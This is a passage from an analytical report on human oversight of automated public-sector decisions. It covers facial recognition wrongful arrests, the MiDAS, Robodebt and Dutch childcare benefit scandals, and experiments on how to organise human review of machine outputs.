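Detroit police ran 100 face searches in 2023 and nine in 2025. With fewer searches, the number of false matches has probably fallen, but the totals do not show that the remaining searches are more accurate. Even if none of the nine led to a wrongful arrest, the true rate of wrongful arrests per search could plausibly be as high as 28 percent. The totals also do not show why officers searched less. Some may have stopped making searches that were unlikely to help, while others may have given up useful ones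 because the rules made them too much trouble, which could leave some crimes unsolved.

### What a count of wrongful arrests can measure

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams, had counted at least 15 wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in the United States by June 2026. These cases show that human review has repeatedly failed to stop a false match from leading to an arrest. The error rate can't be calculated because nobody knows the total number of facial recognition searches or of arrests that followed them.

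The number of wrongful arrests is also unknown. A case is counted only if someone discovers that the suspect was innocent, learns that police used a face search and makes this public. If prosecutors drop the charges after a week, the suspect may never hear about the search. Fifteen known cases would mean about 45 wrongful arrests in all if one in three became public, and about 300 if one in 20 did. A rising count could also mean that lawyers and journalists have become better at finding cases.

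Britain has known cases too. Big Brother Watch names Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours, and mentions a roofer from Harlesden, in London, whose case went to court. The group warns that people may be arrested for crimes in towns where they have never been. A suspect who lives far away can often show that he was at home or at work, which should make such errors easier to catch, but only if officers ask before they arrest him.

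Live facial recognition gives officers an earlier chance to catch a wrong match than a retrospective search does. The British government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* says that an officer who responds to a live alert must have reasonable grounds to believe that the person has committed an offence and that an arrest is justified. The officer can also talk to the person first. Police in Western Australia say they resolved all nine wrong alerts this way. After a retrospective search, officers may not speak to the suspect until after they arrest him, when he may already have been held for hours and his neighbours may have seen police take him away.

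### Comparing the time taken to clear people

Choudhury spent nine hours in custody and Williams about 30. In a case where the mistake was purely human, police in Western Australia confused a man with someone of a similar name, and he spent a night in custody after his first arrest. These times are similar, but they provide almost no evidence about whether officials correct machine or human errors sooner, because the three men were in different countries, at different stages of the legal process, and faced different allegations.

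Larger collections of cases would not necessarily be better, because cases enter them in different ways. Exoneration registers, a major source on mistaken eyewitnesses, list people whom a court convicted and then cleared, often years later. Many known face recognition cases became public after prosecutors dropped the charges before trial.

Suppose that human and machine misidentifications are equally easy to correct. In each group of 1,000 wrongful arrests, officials clear 900 people after two weeks, while courts convict the other 100 and clear them after ten years. Someone who took the human cases from a register of overturned convictions and the machine cases from a list of dropped charges would be comparing the 100 slow human cases with the 900 quick machine cases. They would conclude that machine errors are corrected 260 times as fast, although both kinds are corrected at the same speed.

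The technology's short history adds to this distortion. Police use of face searches has grown quickly, so most people wrongly imprisoned because of one, if there are any, would not yet have had ten years to clear their names. Any list made today would therefore omit the machine errors that take longest to correct.

The categories of human and machine error also overlap. In Detroit, the software suggested Williams, but a person picked him from the line-up and officers decided to arrest him. In Western Australia, a person made the first mistake, but a police database preserved it.

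A fair comparison would start with every arrest for a given offence, such as shop theft, in which police first identified the suspect through either a face search or a witness. Researchers would then follow every case, including those in which nobody complained, until release, dropped charges or a verdict. The inspectorate wants police chiefs to set national requirements for data on retrospective searches by the end of 2027. That data could cover the face searches, but forces would also have to keep equally good records of witness identifications.

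## Case histories of benefit systems that replaced staff

A faulty benefit system can repeat a mistake tens of thousands of times, whereas wrongful arrests usually become known one at a time. When the damage is large enough, courts, auditors and parliaments reconstruct what officials knew and when. They have done so for MiDAS, Michigan's software for finding unemployment fraud; Robodebt, Australia's scheme to recover overpaid benefits; and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. In all three cases, officials carried on for more than a year after the first documented warning.

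### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency lost about a third of its staff in the year before MiDAS began. Wyant (2012), in *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency set to layoff 432 employees*, reports that 255 permanent and 177 temporary employees would be laid off, saving about $35 million a year. About 800 people remained. In August 2012, the agency's staff were already answering fewer than a tenth of the more than one million calls it received.

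Bridge Magazine says MiDAS essentially replaced human beings, but the state attributed the layoffs to a drop in federal funding. Federal money for running the benefit falls when unemployment falls, and Michigan's unemployment rate had dropped from a peak of 14.2 percent to 8.6 percent, according to CNNMoney's *Michigan to lay off 400 unemployment workers* (2012). The agency would probably have cut staff even without MiDAS, but the cuts left fewer people to check the software's results.

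The $47 million system replaced a 30-year-old mainframe. Its goals included better customer service, more accurate data and lower operating costs, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). A contractor also recommended automation because staff considered fraud findings too punitive and were reluctant to make them. This reluctance, described in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, was an informal check on wrong findings.

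According to the court's opinion, MiDAS, which launched on 1 October 2013, compared each claimant's benefits with the wages that employers reported for the same quarter. If an employer did not report the person's weekly earnings, MiDAS divided the quarter's wages equally among its 13 weeks, a practice called income spreading. It flagged anyone who seemed to have received wages and benefits at the same time and sent that person a questionnaire.

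Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 days by post. If they did not reply, MiDAS found them guilty of intentional fraud. It did the same if they chose an answer such as "I needed the money" when asked why they had believed they were entitled to benefits, even if they also denied intentionally giving false information. They then had 30 days to appeal before the agency began collecting the overpayment, interest of 1 percent a month and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. The agency could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

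Kevin Grifka, an electrician, lost his job in February 2014. According to a lawsuit that Bridge Magazine cites, he earned $9,407.13 that quarter before the layoff and nothing afterwards. Spread over the quarter's 13 weeks, this became about $724 a week, including weeks when he was out of work. He visited an agency office three times with his payslips and a layoff notice from his union, but staff only told him to fill in more paperwork. The state seized his tax refund of about $8,500 and returned the money in the summer of 2015, after he turned to a lawyer.

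Claimants effectively had to prove their innocence, often without knowing what they were accused of. MiDAS examined claims from the previous six years, so it posted questionnaires to the online accounts of people who had long since stopped claiming. Its emails did not mention fraud, and it kept sending letters to the same addresses even after earlier ones had come back. The court found strong evidence that these procedures did not meet basic legal standards of fairness. It also noted that someone had opened one claimant's account 22 times between the questionnaire and the fraud finding, so some people who did not reply had a chance to see the accusation.

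Staff could still carry out most stages of a case, including the final decision, but they used the same decision trees as the computer. An employee's name on a file therefore does not prove that anyone weighed the evidence. In Hyon Pak's case, an employee typed in his old handwritten answers and opened an investigation. It was closed about four hours later, and the record labels the closing stages "batch", the term for an automatic step. Another employee still swore that she had decided the case herself.

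### Error rates with and without staff

The agency later re-examined all the fraud findings from this period that claimants had not appealed. The results come from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), and the last column is calculated from its rounded percentages.

| Original decision | Cases | Fraud findings reversed | Approximate number reversed |
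|---|---|---|---|
| By computer program | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Begun by computer program, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The better-known figure of 93 percent, from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), covers only the first cases the agency reviewed. The agency reversed 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades (2017).

The table suggests that investigators caught most of the errors, though the published figures do not include the number of cases they dropped, and the two groups differed in ways that could explain much of the gap. This estimate assumes that 85 of every 100 cases investigators received were wrong and that they approved all 15 correct ones. For 44 percent of the approved findings to be wrong, they would have approved about 12 wrong ones, since 12 / (12 + 15) = 0.44, and caught the other 73 of the 85 errors, or 86 percent.

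In the cases with staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had also been in contact with the claimant, according to its *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). By contrast, when the US Department of Labor examined findings of intentional fraud, it found that most were automatic decisions against people who had not returned the questionnaire. The Michigan agency's examiners later reversed every finding based on a failure to reply. Many of the reversals in the first row therefore result from this general rule, and some of those claimants may have committed fraud.

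A general rule also explains much of the second row. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for the first 6,872 reversals among 14,454 cases with staff involvement. In 72 percent of these reversals, the original finding relied on averaged wages, which the Department of Labor no longer allowed. The agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not cooperate. Reversals for all other reasons were only about 13 percent of the cases reviewed.

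The burden of proof changed between MiDAS's finding and the review. An employer's failure to give weekly figures counted against the claimant when MiDAS made the finding, but in the claimant's favour during the review. The same file could therefore lead to opposite results, so the reversal rate partly measures this change.

Some reversals relied on evidence that the original reviewer did not have. In 15 percent, staff later contacted the claimant and learned something new, and in 7.5 percent the agency received the relevant information only after its decision. Officials who lacked this information were not biased under the strict definition of automation bias, but they had less excuse for accepting averaged wages. One claimant's notice listed earnings of exactly $733.45 for every week from early April to late June 2014, which should have made a reviewer ask where the figure came from.

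A claimant could also still owe money after a reversal. The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. This is the agency's account of its own mistakes, but the distinction matters because a penalty of four times the overpayment requires proof of intent.

Even the split between automated and human decisions is uncertain. The table lists 64 percent of the findings as decided by computer. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the agency estimated that only about 14.8 percent might have resulted from "auto-adjudication" as claimants in an earlier lawsuit used the term.

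The figures show that the agency later withdrew roughly 9,900 findings in which staff had been involved. They cannot be used to calculate an error rate for people working without MiDAS, because the review did not cover earlier findings, such as the 10,535 from 2012. The number of findings had already risen sharply between 2009 and 2012. It fell to 7,164 in 2013, then jumped to 23,385 in MiDAS's first full year.

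Appeals corrected few of the errors, resolving only 4,955 cases, about 7 percent of the total. Judges upheld only 8 percent of the fraud findings they considered, according to a state audit described in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). People with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal, so errors may have been less common among the findings that were not appealed. But the agency eventually reversed about 44,000 of those findings.

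### Australia's averaged incomes

Robodebt used a rule much like Michigan's income spreading, but over a whole year. Australia's government launched it in mid-2015, hoping to save billions of dollars, according to InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023). The Department of Human Services divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 to estimate their earnings in each fortnight, the period for which people reported income. If the estimate differed from what the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt, according to Information Age.

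Suppose that a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and nothing for the second half, when she correctly receives a benefit of $550 a fortnight. Her tax record shows 13 × $2,000 = $26,000. Averaging assigns her

$26,000 / 26 = $1,000

in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no work. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, which is simpler than the real rules. With an income of $1,000, she would be entitled to only $100, so the system calculates an overpayment of $450 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, she appears to owe $5,850, although she reported everything truthfully and owes nothing.

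A man who earned $1,000 every fortnight, hid the income and claimed the same benefit for half the year would really owe $5,850. His tax record would also show $26,000. Even a careful reviewer who sees only the annual total cannot distinguish him from the woman, so the reviewer's sensitivity (d′ in signal detection theory) is zero. The reviewer needs payslips or bank statements from the fortnights in question to tell them apart.

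Averaging works well for people with steady earnings. But people generally claim unemployment benefits when their earnings stop, so the system was least accurate for many of the people it was meant to assess.

Before Robodebt, staff investigated differences between tax and benefit records and could ask employers for details. Robodebt saved this labour by leaving recipients to explain the differences. Some had to find payslips from years earlier, since the scheme covered overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Staff still dealt with recipients and disputes, but an official who checked only the division of annual income by 26 fortnights would have confirmed the debt.

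Tribunals had better information and repeatedly rejected Robodebt's income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each decision corrected one person's debt, but for years the department kept applying the rule to everyone else.

Under Robodebt, the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, or about $2,000 each. It reached a settlement worth $1.2 billion in 2020, according to The New Daily (2023). According to its outline, the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* examined what it called the unreality of the projected savings, as well as the costs of running the scheme, defending it and cancelling the debts. A forecast that counts every debt calculated by averaging income as money owed will include the system's errors in the savings.

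After the inquiry, the responsible minister said the government had created thousands of permanent public service jobs. More staff could restore the checks that Robodebt removed, but only if they have the time and authority to examine more than a person's annual income.

### Model, officials and law in the Netherlands

The algorithm caused only part of the harm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which is often cited as an example of a harmful algorithm. A risk model selected applications for officials to check. Officials then decided whether a parent had done something wrong, and the law, as officials and judges interpreted it, determined how much the parent had to repay.

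By early 2021, the Dutch data protection authority had established that nationality was used unlawfully in the process, but it was still unclear how it had affected the risk profiling, according to DutchNews.nl (2021). *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (DutchNews.nl, 2024) reports that a later parliamentary inquiry found dual nationality had counted as a risk factor. A model that uses nationality this way can send more people from some groups to be checked even if their applications contain no more errors. But a high score alone did not oblige an official to accuse anyone of fraud.

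From 2012, the tax authority treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their own share of the childcare costs. It stopped their benefit without giving reasons, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). NL Times' coverage of a later parliamentary hearing quotes the statement, "They were not automated decisions. Someone purposefully made that decision." Officials may have deferred to the model when choosing whom to investigate, but treating a mistake on a form as fraud was a policy.

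A small mistake could then leave a parent with a ruinous debt. Until October 2019, officials and the highest administrative court interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not account for part of their childcare costs might have to repay the entire benefit. For example, a mother who had received €10,000 but could not prove that she had paid €200 of her own share might owe all €10,000. A more accurate model or a more attentive reviewer would not have prevented this injustice, because the model could have correctly flagged an error in her file and the official could have correctly found that €200 was missing.

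Parents also couldn't rely on an independent reviewer to reject the rule. Ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges all contributed to the affair, according to a parliamentary report described in DutchNews.nl's *'Unparalleled wrong' was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). When a judge applies the same rule as the official, an appeal can correct a mistake of fact but not the harshness of the rule. Parents who didn't know why they had lost their benefit also had little chance of finding such a mistake.

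Staff cuts did damage before cases reached reviewers. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024) reports that budget cuts and digitisation left people with less help completing forms, while stricter fraud laws led agencies to punish innocent mistakes more harshly. An office that cuts its help desk can therefore cause more errors even if it keeps every reviewer. The article does not give the number of jobs lost, so the size of this effect is unknown.

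### How long repair took

If machine errors are easier to repair than human ones, we would expect officials to act quickly once they learned of a fault. The table gives the main dates, which are least precise for the Dutch case because it had no single system for officials to switch off.

| Case | Start | First documented warning | Suspension | Start of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | October 2013 | April 2014 | August 2015 | By May 2017 |
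| Robodebt | Mid-2015 | Late 2014, inside government; by end of 2016, in public | November 2019 | 2020 |
| Dutch childcare benefit | 2012 | From 2010, on fraud policy; 2017, on childcare benefit | October 2019 for the repayment rule; by February 2021 for this kind of risk profiling | By November 2020 |

In Michigan, the MiDAS system accused a claimant of fraud as if he had not reported quitting his job, although he had. At the hearing, the agency's representative conceded that he had committed no fraud. On 29 April 2014, less than seven months after the system's launch, a judge blamed "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system", according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. The agency stopped its automatic fraud findings about 15 months later, on 7 August 2015.

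The agency may not have understood the problem in April, since one ruling could have been about an isolated mistake. By September, another judge had blamed the software for failing to read the facts in a case, and the agency's consultant had twice reported difficulties with records from the old system. The agency still took another 11 months to act. If its findings were spread evenly over MiDAS's 22 months, more than two thirds came after the April ruling, including roughly 30,000 that it later reversed.

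The error in Robodebt was even easier to detect, because it was in a rule that anyone could check with a calculator, without auditing the software. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not support debts based on income averaging. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government continued the scheme for almost three more years. The inquiry heard that officials had ignored advice and serious questions about whether the scheme was legal.

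In the Netherlands, the National Ombudsman had criticised the government's harsh fraud policy since 2010 and reported on childcare benefit in 2017. He later told parliament that a lot of suffering could have been avoided if politicians had taken his office's reports seriously. Getting a full account from officials was difficult even after the scandal became public. According to NL Times' *Officials in childcare benefits scandal investigated for lying to Parliament committee* (2022), investigators decided in June 2021 to examine whether top officials had committed perjury before a parliamentary committee, though that decision does not establish that they had.

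In both Michigan and Australia, the longest delay before the suspension was therefore between the warning and the admission that it was right. The technical repair was comparatively easy, because Michigan could switch off automatic decisions and Australia could stop treating an average as proof of a debt without first retraining hundreds of officials. The cases support the claim that a shared rule is easy to change, but neither agency changed its rule soon after learning it was wrong.

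Officials had a financial reason to doubt the warnings. Michigan's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, and SBAM, a small-business association, attributes the growth partly to MiDAS. In August 2015, the month the agency stopped the automatic findings, state officials were still saying that MiDAS saved money and rooted out fraud, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015). The Volokh Conspiracy's *System Errors and Due Process* argues that even large, well-resourced agencies lack incentives to audit themselves. An agency that runs a fraud system may even have an incentive to avoid an audit, since wrong findings bring in money until someone reverses them.

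Officials stopped MiDAS's automatic findings after 22 months, Robodebt after more than four years, and the Dutch repayment rule, which depended most on human decisions and law, after more than seven. This is only weak evidence that officials correct machine errors faster than human ones, because the cases involved different countries, laws and pressures to stop. In Michigan, a group of claimants sued officials four months before the agency acted, and without that lawsuit the automatic findings might have lasted much longer.

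### Redress after the system stops

People do not get their money back just because an agency switches off a system. Michigan at first argued that state law prevented it from reviewing cases more than a year old. A congressman replied that, according to the US Department of Labor, this limit did not apply to cases the state had handled improperly (Michigan Public, 2016). In early February 2017, a year and a half after the automatic findings stopped, the agency was still taking a quarter of one man's pay because of a fraud finding. In August 2017, it said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

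Claimants who also wanted damages waited longer. In July 2022, Michigan's supreme court allowed their seven-year-old lawsuit to continue (WCMU, *Michigan Supreme Court says victims of jobless benefits system failure can seek*, 2022). In January 2024, more than eight years after the agency turned off the automatic decisions, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024).

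In the separate federal case, the judge refused to let the claimants sue as a class, partly because the amount of human input had varied from case to case. Some people had also received confusing notices, while others had received none. The courts therefore could not settle the claims together, even though engineers could repair the fault for everyone at once. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sutton, 2023), an appeals court later ruled in favour of two agency supervisors because the remaining claimants had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

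Dutch officials faced the opposite risk of paying too freely. The finance ministry gave €30,000 or more to at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, despite warnings from officials, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The report is based on internal documents and interviews with seven people involved. If it is right, these payments cost at least €600 million.

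Compensation is also a form of screening, with its own false positives and false negatives. If officials demand little evidence, they pay victims sooner but also pay people who were not harmed. Demanding more makes victims prove their case again, often to the organisation that once refused to believe them. An official under pressure to improve either speed or the soundness of assessments can easily worsen the other. The Netherlands Court of Audit (2020) set out to examine both how quickly parents received their money and whether the procedures for assessing them were sound.

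### Failures that attract inquiries

Parliaments seldom investigate faults that agencies fix quickly, so famous failures cannot show how long agencies usually take to repair a system. Allegheny County's quick repair of its newborn scores, for example, is known mainly because researchers studied the tool's records. Other agencies may have repaired similar faults without publishing anything, and some may have faults that nobody has discovered. The typical repair could therefore be faster or slower than these cases suggest.

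The Dutch tax authority also had a success with risk models, which attracted much less attention than the scandal. The models selected tax returns for inspectors, who corrected any errors. The share of selected returns with errors rose from 17 to 34 percent, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Tax and Customs Administration books good results using risk models* (2019). About two thirds of the selected returns were still correct, and the figures do not show whether inspectors wrongly "corrected" some of those, or how many errors remained in the returns they never saw.

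The cases also do not show how much losing staff contributed to the errors. Michigan's unemployment agency laid off a third of its workers a year before it introduced MiDAS, so its later errors reflect the combined effects of the software, the staff shortage and the harsh penalties. Studies of officials' workloads give better evidence that officials decide differently when they have less time, but they do not show what happens when an agency automates at the same time. To separate the effects of automation and staff cuts, researchers would need to compare offices that introduced the same system on different dates, some with cuts and some without, and re-examine a random sample of decisions from each. The sample would have to include claims that nobody flagged and refusals that nobody appealed.

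## Tests of ways to organise review, and the rules that require it

Agencies can try to improve review by changing what reviewers see, what they know about the system or which cases reach them. Changing which cases reach them has the best experimental support so far and also saves staff time. The law instead mostly requires that a person take part in the decision, and it seldom requires anyone to test whether that person catches errors.

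### Judging before seeing the output

Under this procedure, a reviewer examines the case and records her answer before she sees the system's output, then gives a final answer. A label therefore cannot lower her standard of evidence while she forms her first answer. Reviewers who normally accept flags without examining the case would also have to examine it.

But a reviewer who judges a case before seeing the system's verdict can still be misled if she is allowed to change her answer. In the time-pressure experiment by Hua and colleagues, participants answered first but sometimes still gave up a right answer for the system's wrong one. Nobody in that experiment saw the verdict first, so it cannot show whether that order, which is the usual one, is worse. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) cites a hiring experiment by Langer and colleagues that did compare the two orders.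 People who studied the applicants before receiving an automated ranking were more satisfied with their decisions and felt more capable than people who received the ranking first, but neither outcome measures accuracy.

An agency could make better use of the first judgement by sending disagreements to a second person, but this creates a lot of work when the system is accurate. The hypothetical reviewer who is right 75 percent of the time disagrees with 25.5 percent of the flags from a system that is wrong 1 percent of the time. In an agency with 1,800 flags a day, that means 459 second checks. About 14 of these involve an error by the system, and the other 445 involve a mistake by the reviewer.

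Hiding the output is also difficult, because in many agencies reviewers see only flagged cases and so know what the system decided. To hide it, the agency would have to mix in unflagged cases. If it flags 1,800 cases a day, adding one unflagged case for every four flagged means 450 more files. At eight minutes each, these take 60 hours, a day's work for seven or eight full-time reviewers. Comparing 450 pairs of faces at six seconds each takes only 45 minutes. Adding unflagged cases would also give reviewers a chance to catch omission errors.

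### Warnings and reminders of responsibility

A warning is the quickest remedy, since it takes a minute to read. Kupfer and colleagues tested two versions of a warning on 93 people, nine in ten of them full-time students. Participants acted as personnel managers and used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, with at most ten minutes per job. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' profiles.

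A control group read about how the dashboard worked. Another group also read that similar systems make errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. A third group read that European data protection law made participants responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain their reasons afterwards.

The warning about errors led people to check somewhat more. For the first job, the warned group opened an average of 15 detailed pages, compared with 8 in the control group. For the second, they spent 32 seconds reading applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15. But they did not choose significantly better applicants. They picked 4.4 of the five suitable applicants for each job, while the control group picked 4.1 for the first and 4.5 for the second. With so few participants, the warning could have improved the first result by as much as 0.7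 applicants or slightly worsened it. Most people also scored close to the maximum, which left little room for improvement.

The warned group nevertheless gave their own decisions a higher rating than the control group gave theirs (4.3 against 3.7 on a five-point scale). If a supervisor asked staff whether the warning had helped, they would probably say it had.

Telling participants they were responsible made them report feeling more responsible but did not change their checking or their choices. This is weaker evidence about real accountability, because participants would only have to explain themselves to a researcher, while an official may face an inquiry or lose her job.

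Across all participants, those who checked more chose better applicants, and Kupfer and colleagues conclude that agencies should inform people about errors. But the more careful participants may have been better at the task anyway, and the group prompted to check more did not do detectably better. Fysh and Bindemann's study gives no more reason to be confident that warnings work, since students warned to check every pair caught about half of the wrong "same" labels.

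### Hidden test cases

Airport X-ray machines can insert an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a real bag. The machine then shows the screener that the threat was fictional, whether she reported it or missed it. This procedure, called threat image projection, gives supervisors a count of what staff missed when they did not know they were being tested. Few benefit offices or police forces have such a count.

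A benefit office could do the same with invented claimants whose papers show that the flag is wrong. If the agency with 1,800 flags a day added 36 such files, reviewing them would take 4.8 hours, or 2 percent of the day's work, not counting the time to prepare them. Estimating a catch rate near 50 percent to within about ten points takes 96 test files, so the agency could measure its reviewers as a group in less than three days. Measuring each of 30 reviewers to the same precision would take 80 working days, because each would receive only 1.2 test files a day.

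Test cases also make wrong flags less rare, but the increase is too small to do much by itself to counter the low-prevalence effect. If 1 percent of real flags are wrong, adding test cases raises the share to about 3 percent. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.35 who considers both kinds of mistake equally bad would still make the fewest mistakes by accepting about 97 percent of the wrong flags. Any improvement would have to come from the feedback or from reviewers knowing that someone will notice a miss.

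If the errors in the test files are more obvious than real ones, the catch rate will lead the agency to overestimate its reviewers. The agency could base the files on errors exposed by appeals, but these may be easier to spot than errors nobody has found. Tests are also easier to run in luggage screening than in benefit offices, because the operator can finish one in seconds, before anyone opens the bag. An invented claimant's file must look real for several minutes, and staff may try to telephone the claimant.

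### Dividing cases between machine and person

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested selective automation, in which the machine decides some cases alone and people decide the rest. Participants judged whether factual statements were true. Let *x* be the machine's estimate of the chance that a statement is true. The estimates must be calibrated, which means that 70 percent of the statements rated 0.7 really are true. If the machine decides alone, it chooses the more likely answer and is right with probability

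max(*x*, 1 − *x*).

Let *V*(*x*) be the chance that a person who sees the estimate decides correctly. A person should decide the case only when

*V*(*x*) > max(*x*, 1 − *x*).

To estimate *V*, the researchers asked 1,501 Americans in July 2024 to judge 30 statements each. The statements came from a database built on Wikipedia, and about 65 percent were true. Participants saw an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o, could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. When the machine rated true and false equally likely (*x* = 0.5), people were right 62 percent of the time and the machine 50 percent. When *x* was below 0.33 or above 0.69, the machine did better alone. The best division therefore gave people the cases between those values, a little under half of the total.

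If people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are shown, one curve can predict the results of many ways of dividing the work between people and the machine. Agarwal and colleagues tested these predictions in September 2024 on about 2,000 new participants, who judged eight statements under each of five arrangements. All the predictions were within two points of the results. The table also includes the machine working alone, and its times are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw.

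| Who decides | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 73.3% | 0 seconds |
| People without the estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People with the estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People with one of three levels of estimate | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| Machine when confident, otherwise people with the estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Machine when confident, otherwise people without it | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

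Dividing the cases between people and the machine was more accurate than having people review everything, and it took less than half the time. The best division got 16 more statements right per 1,000 than the machine alone. This required about 5.6 hours of human work, or 21 minutes per additional correct answer. Showing people the estimate made no detectable difference once the machine handled the high-confidence cases.

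People with the estimate did worse than the machine because they gave it too little weight. They also made less effort when the estimate was more certain, spending about 40 percent less time on a statement when *x* was 1 than when it was 0.5. Someone can search for less time and still prefer her own hasty impression to the machine's answer. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the underweighting mainly to people's overconfidence in their own evidence. In their model, correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while making people trust the machine as much as it deserved would add only 0.1. Their reduced effort did little harm to the quality of their own evidence.

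The best division of statements between people and the machine changes as the machine improves. In an August 2026 revision, the researchers applied the same curve to GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model with access to the web. The model alone was right about 86.4 percent of the time. The best division would give people 13.9 percent of the statements but raise accuracy by only 0.4 points, and showing people the estimate for every statement would lower accuracy to 83 percent. Both results are predictions, because nobody repeated the experiment with the new model.

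If an agency adopted this division, no one would review the machine's confident mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol would be wrong on roughly one in ten of the statements it decided alone, according to the database's labels. The true share is probably lower, since 12 of 20 apparent errors that the researchers examined came from wrong or ambiguous labels. But a fault such as missing data could make it much higher. The missing family histories in Allegheny County lowered scores without lowering the tool's confidence in them, so a rule based on confidence would have kept many of those cases from the workers who corrected them. Reviewing a random sample of automated decisions would expose such a fault, though a larger sample would take more work.

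Accuracy also counts both kinds of mistake equally. A benefit agency that considers a wrongful refusal much worse than a wrongful payment should replace accuracy with a measure of harm, and would then send more proposed refusals to human reviewers. The method allows this, but the agency would need to know the correct decisions in many past cases. Michigan's MiDAS also divided cases between computer and staff, but it decided many cases alone because claimants had not replied, and a missing reply was little evidence that the computer's decision was right.

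### Combining two estimates by formula

Instead of letting a person weigh the machine's estimate, an agency could combine the two by formula. Suppose that the system puts the chance of fraud at *x* and a reviewer who has not seen that figure puts it at *s*. If *b* is the share of all claims that are fraudulent and the two judgements are independent apart from the truth about the claim, the combined odds of fraud are

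[*x*/(1 − *x*)] × [*s*/(1 − *s*)] ÷ [*b*/(1 − *b*)].

If 10 percent of all claims are fraudulent, and the system puts the probability that a particular claim is fraudulent at 80 percent while the reviewer puts it at 30 percent, the combined odds of fraud are 4 × 0.43 ÷ 0.11 = 15.4, or a probability of 94 percent. The reviewer's estimate is lower than the system's, but it still makes fraud more likely because it is three times the usual rate. Someone who combined the figures in her head would probably settle between 30 and 80 percent.

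The formula works only if each estimate matches how often the outcome actually occurs. In the fact-checking experiment, 29 percent of the statements that participants called certainly false were true, so an agency would first have to correct people's estimates against known answers. If the reviewer and the system rely on the same misleading document, the formula also counts that document twice.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how well a statistical rule could do using both the machine's estimates and participants' answers. It reached 75.3 percent, about two percentage points more than the participants but hardly more than selective automation. Participants had already seen the machine's estimate, so this is not a clean test of combining independent judgements. Independent answers might have added more information, or less if people had made less effort.

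Combining estimates takes as much staff time as judging first, since a person must examine every case without seeing the machine's output. It also changes the reviewer's job from deciding the case to supplying a number for a formula, so a claimant she would have approved can be refused.

### Oversight of a discriminatory system

A reviewer may notice what a system is doing and follow it anyway. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a 2023 test of this for the European Commission's research centre. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals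 earned more if they chose well.

About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third received grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received them from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told AI users which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

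The professionals followed the two systems equally often, but did not follow either very often. Even when one applicant had a grade two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. They would have earned significantly more by always following the system. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the result to algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

The generic system, which was discriminatory, still changed who got the job or the loan. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the generic one. The generic system also made the professionals less likely to choose Italians. A low rate of agreement therefore doesn't prove that reviewers have neutralised a system's bias, because small shifts in the same direction add up across many decisions.

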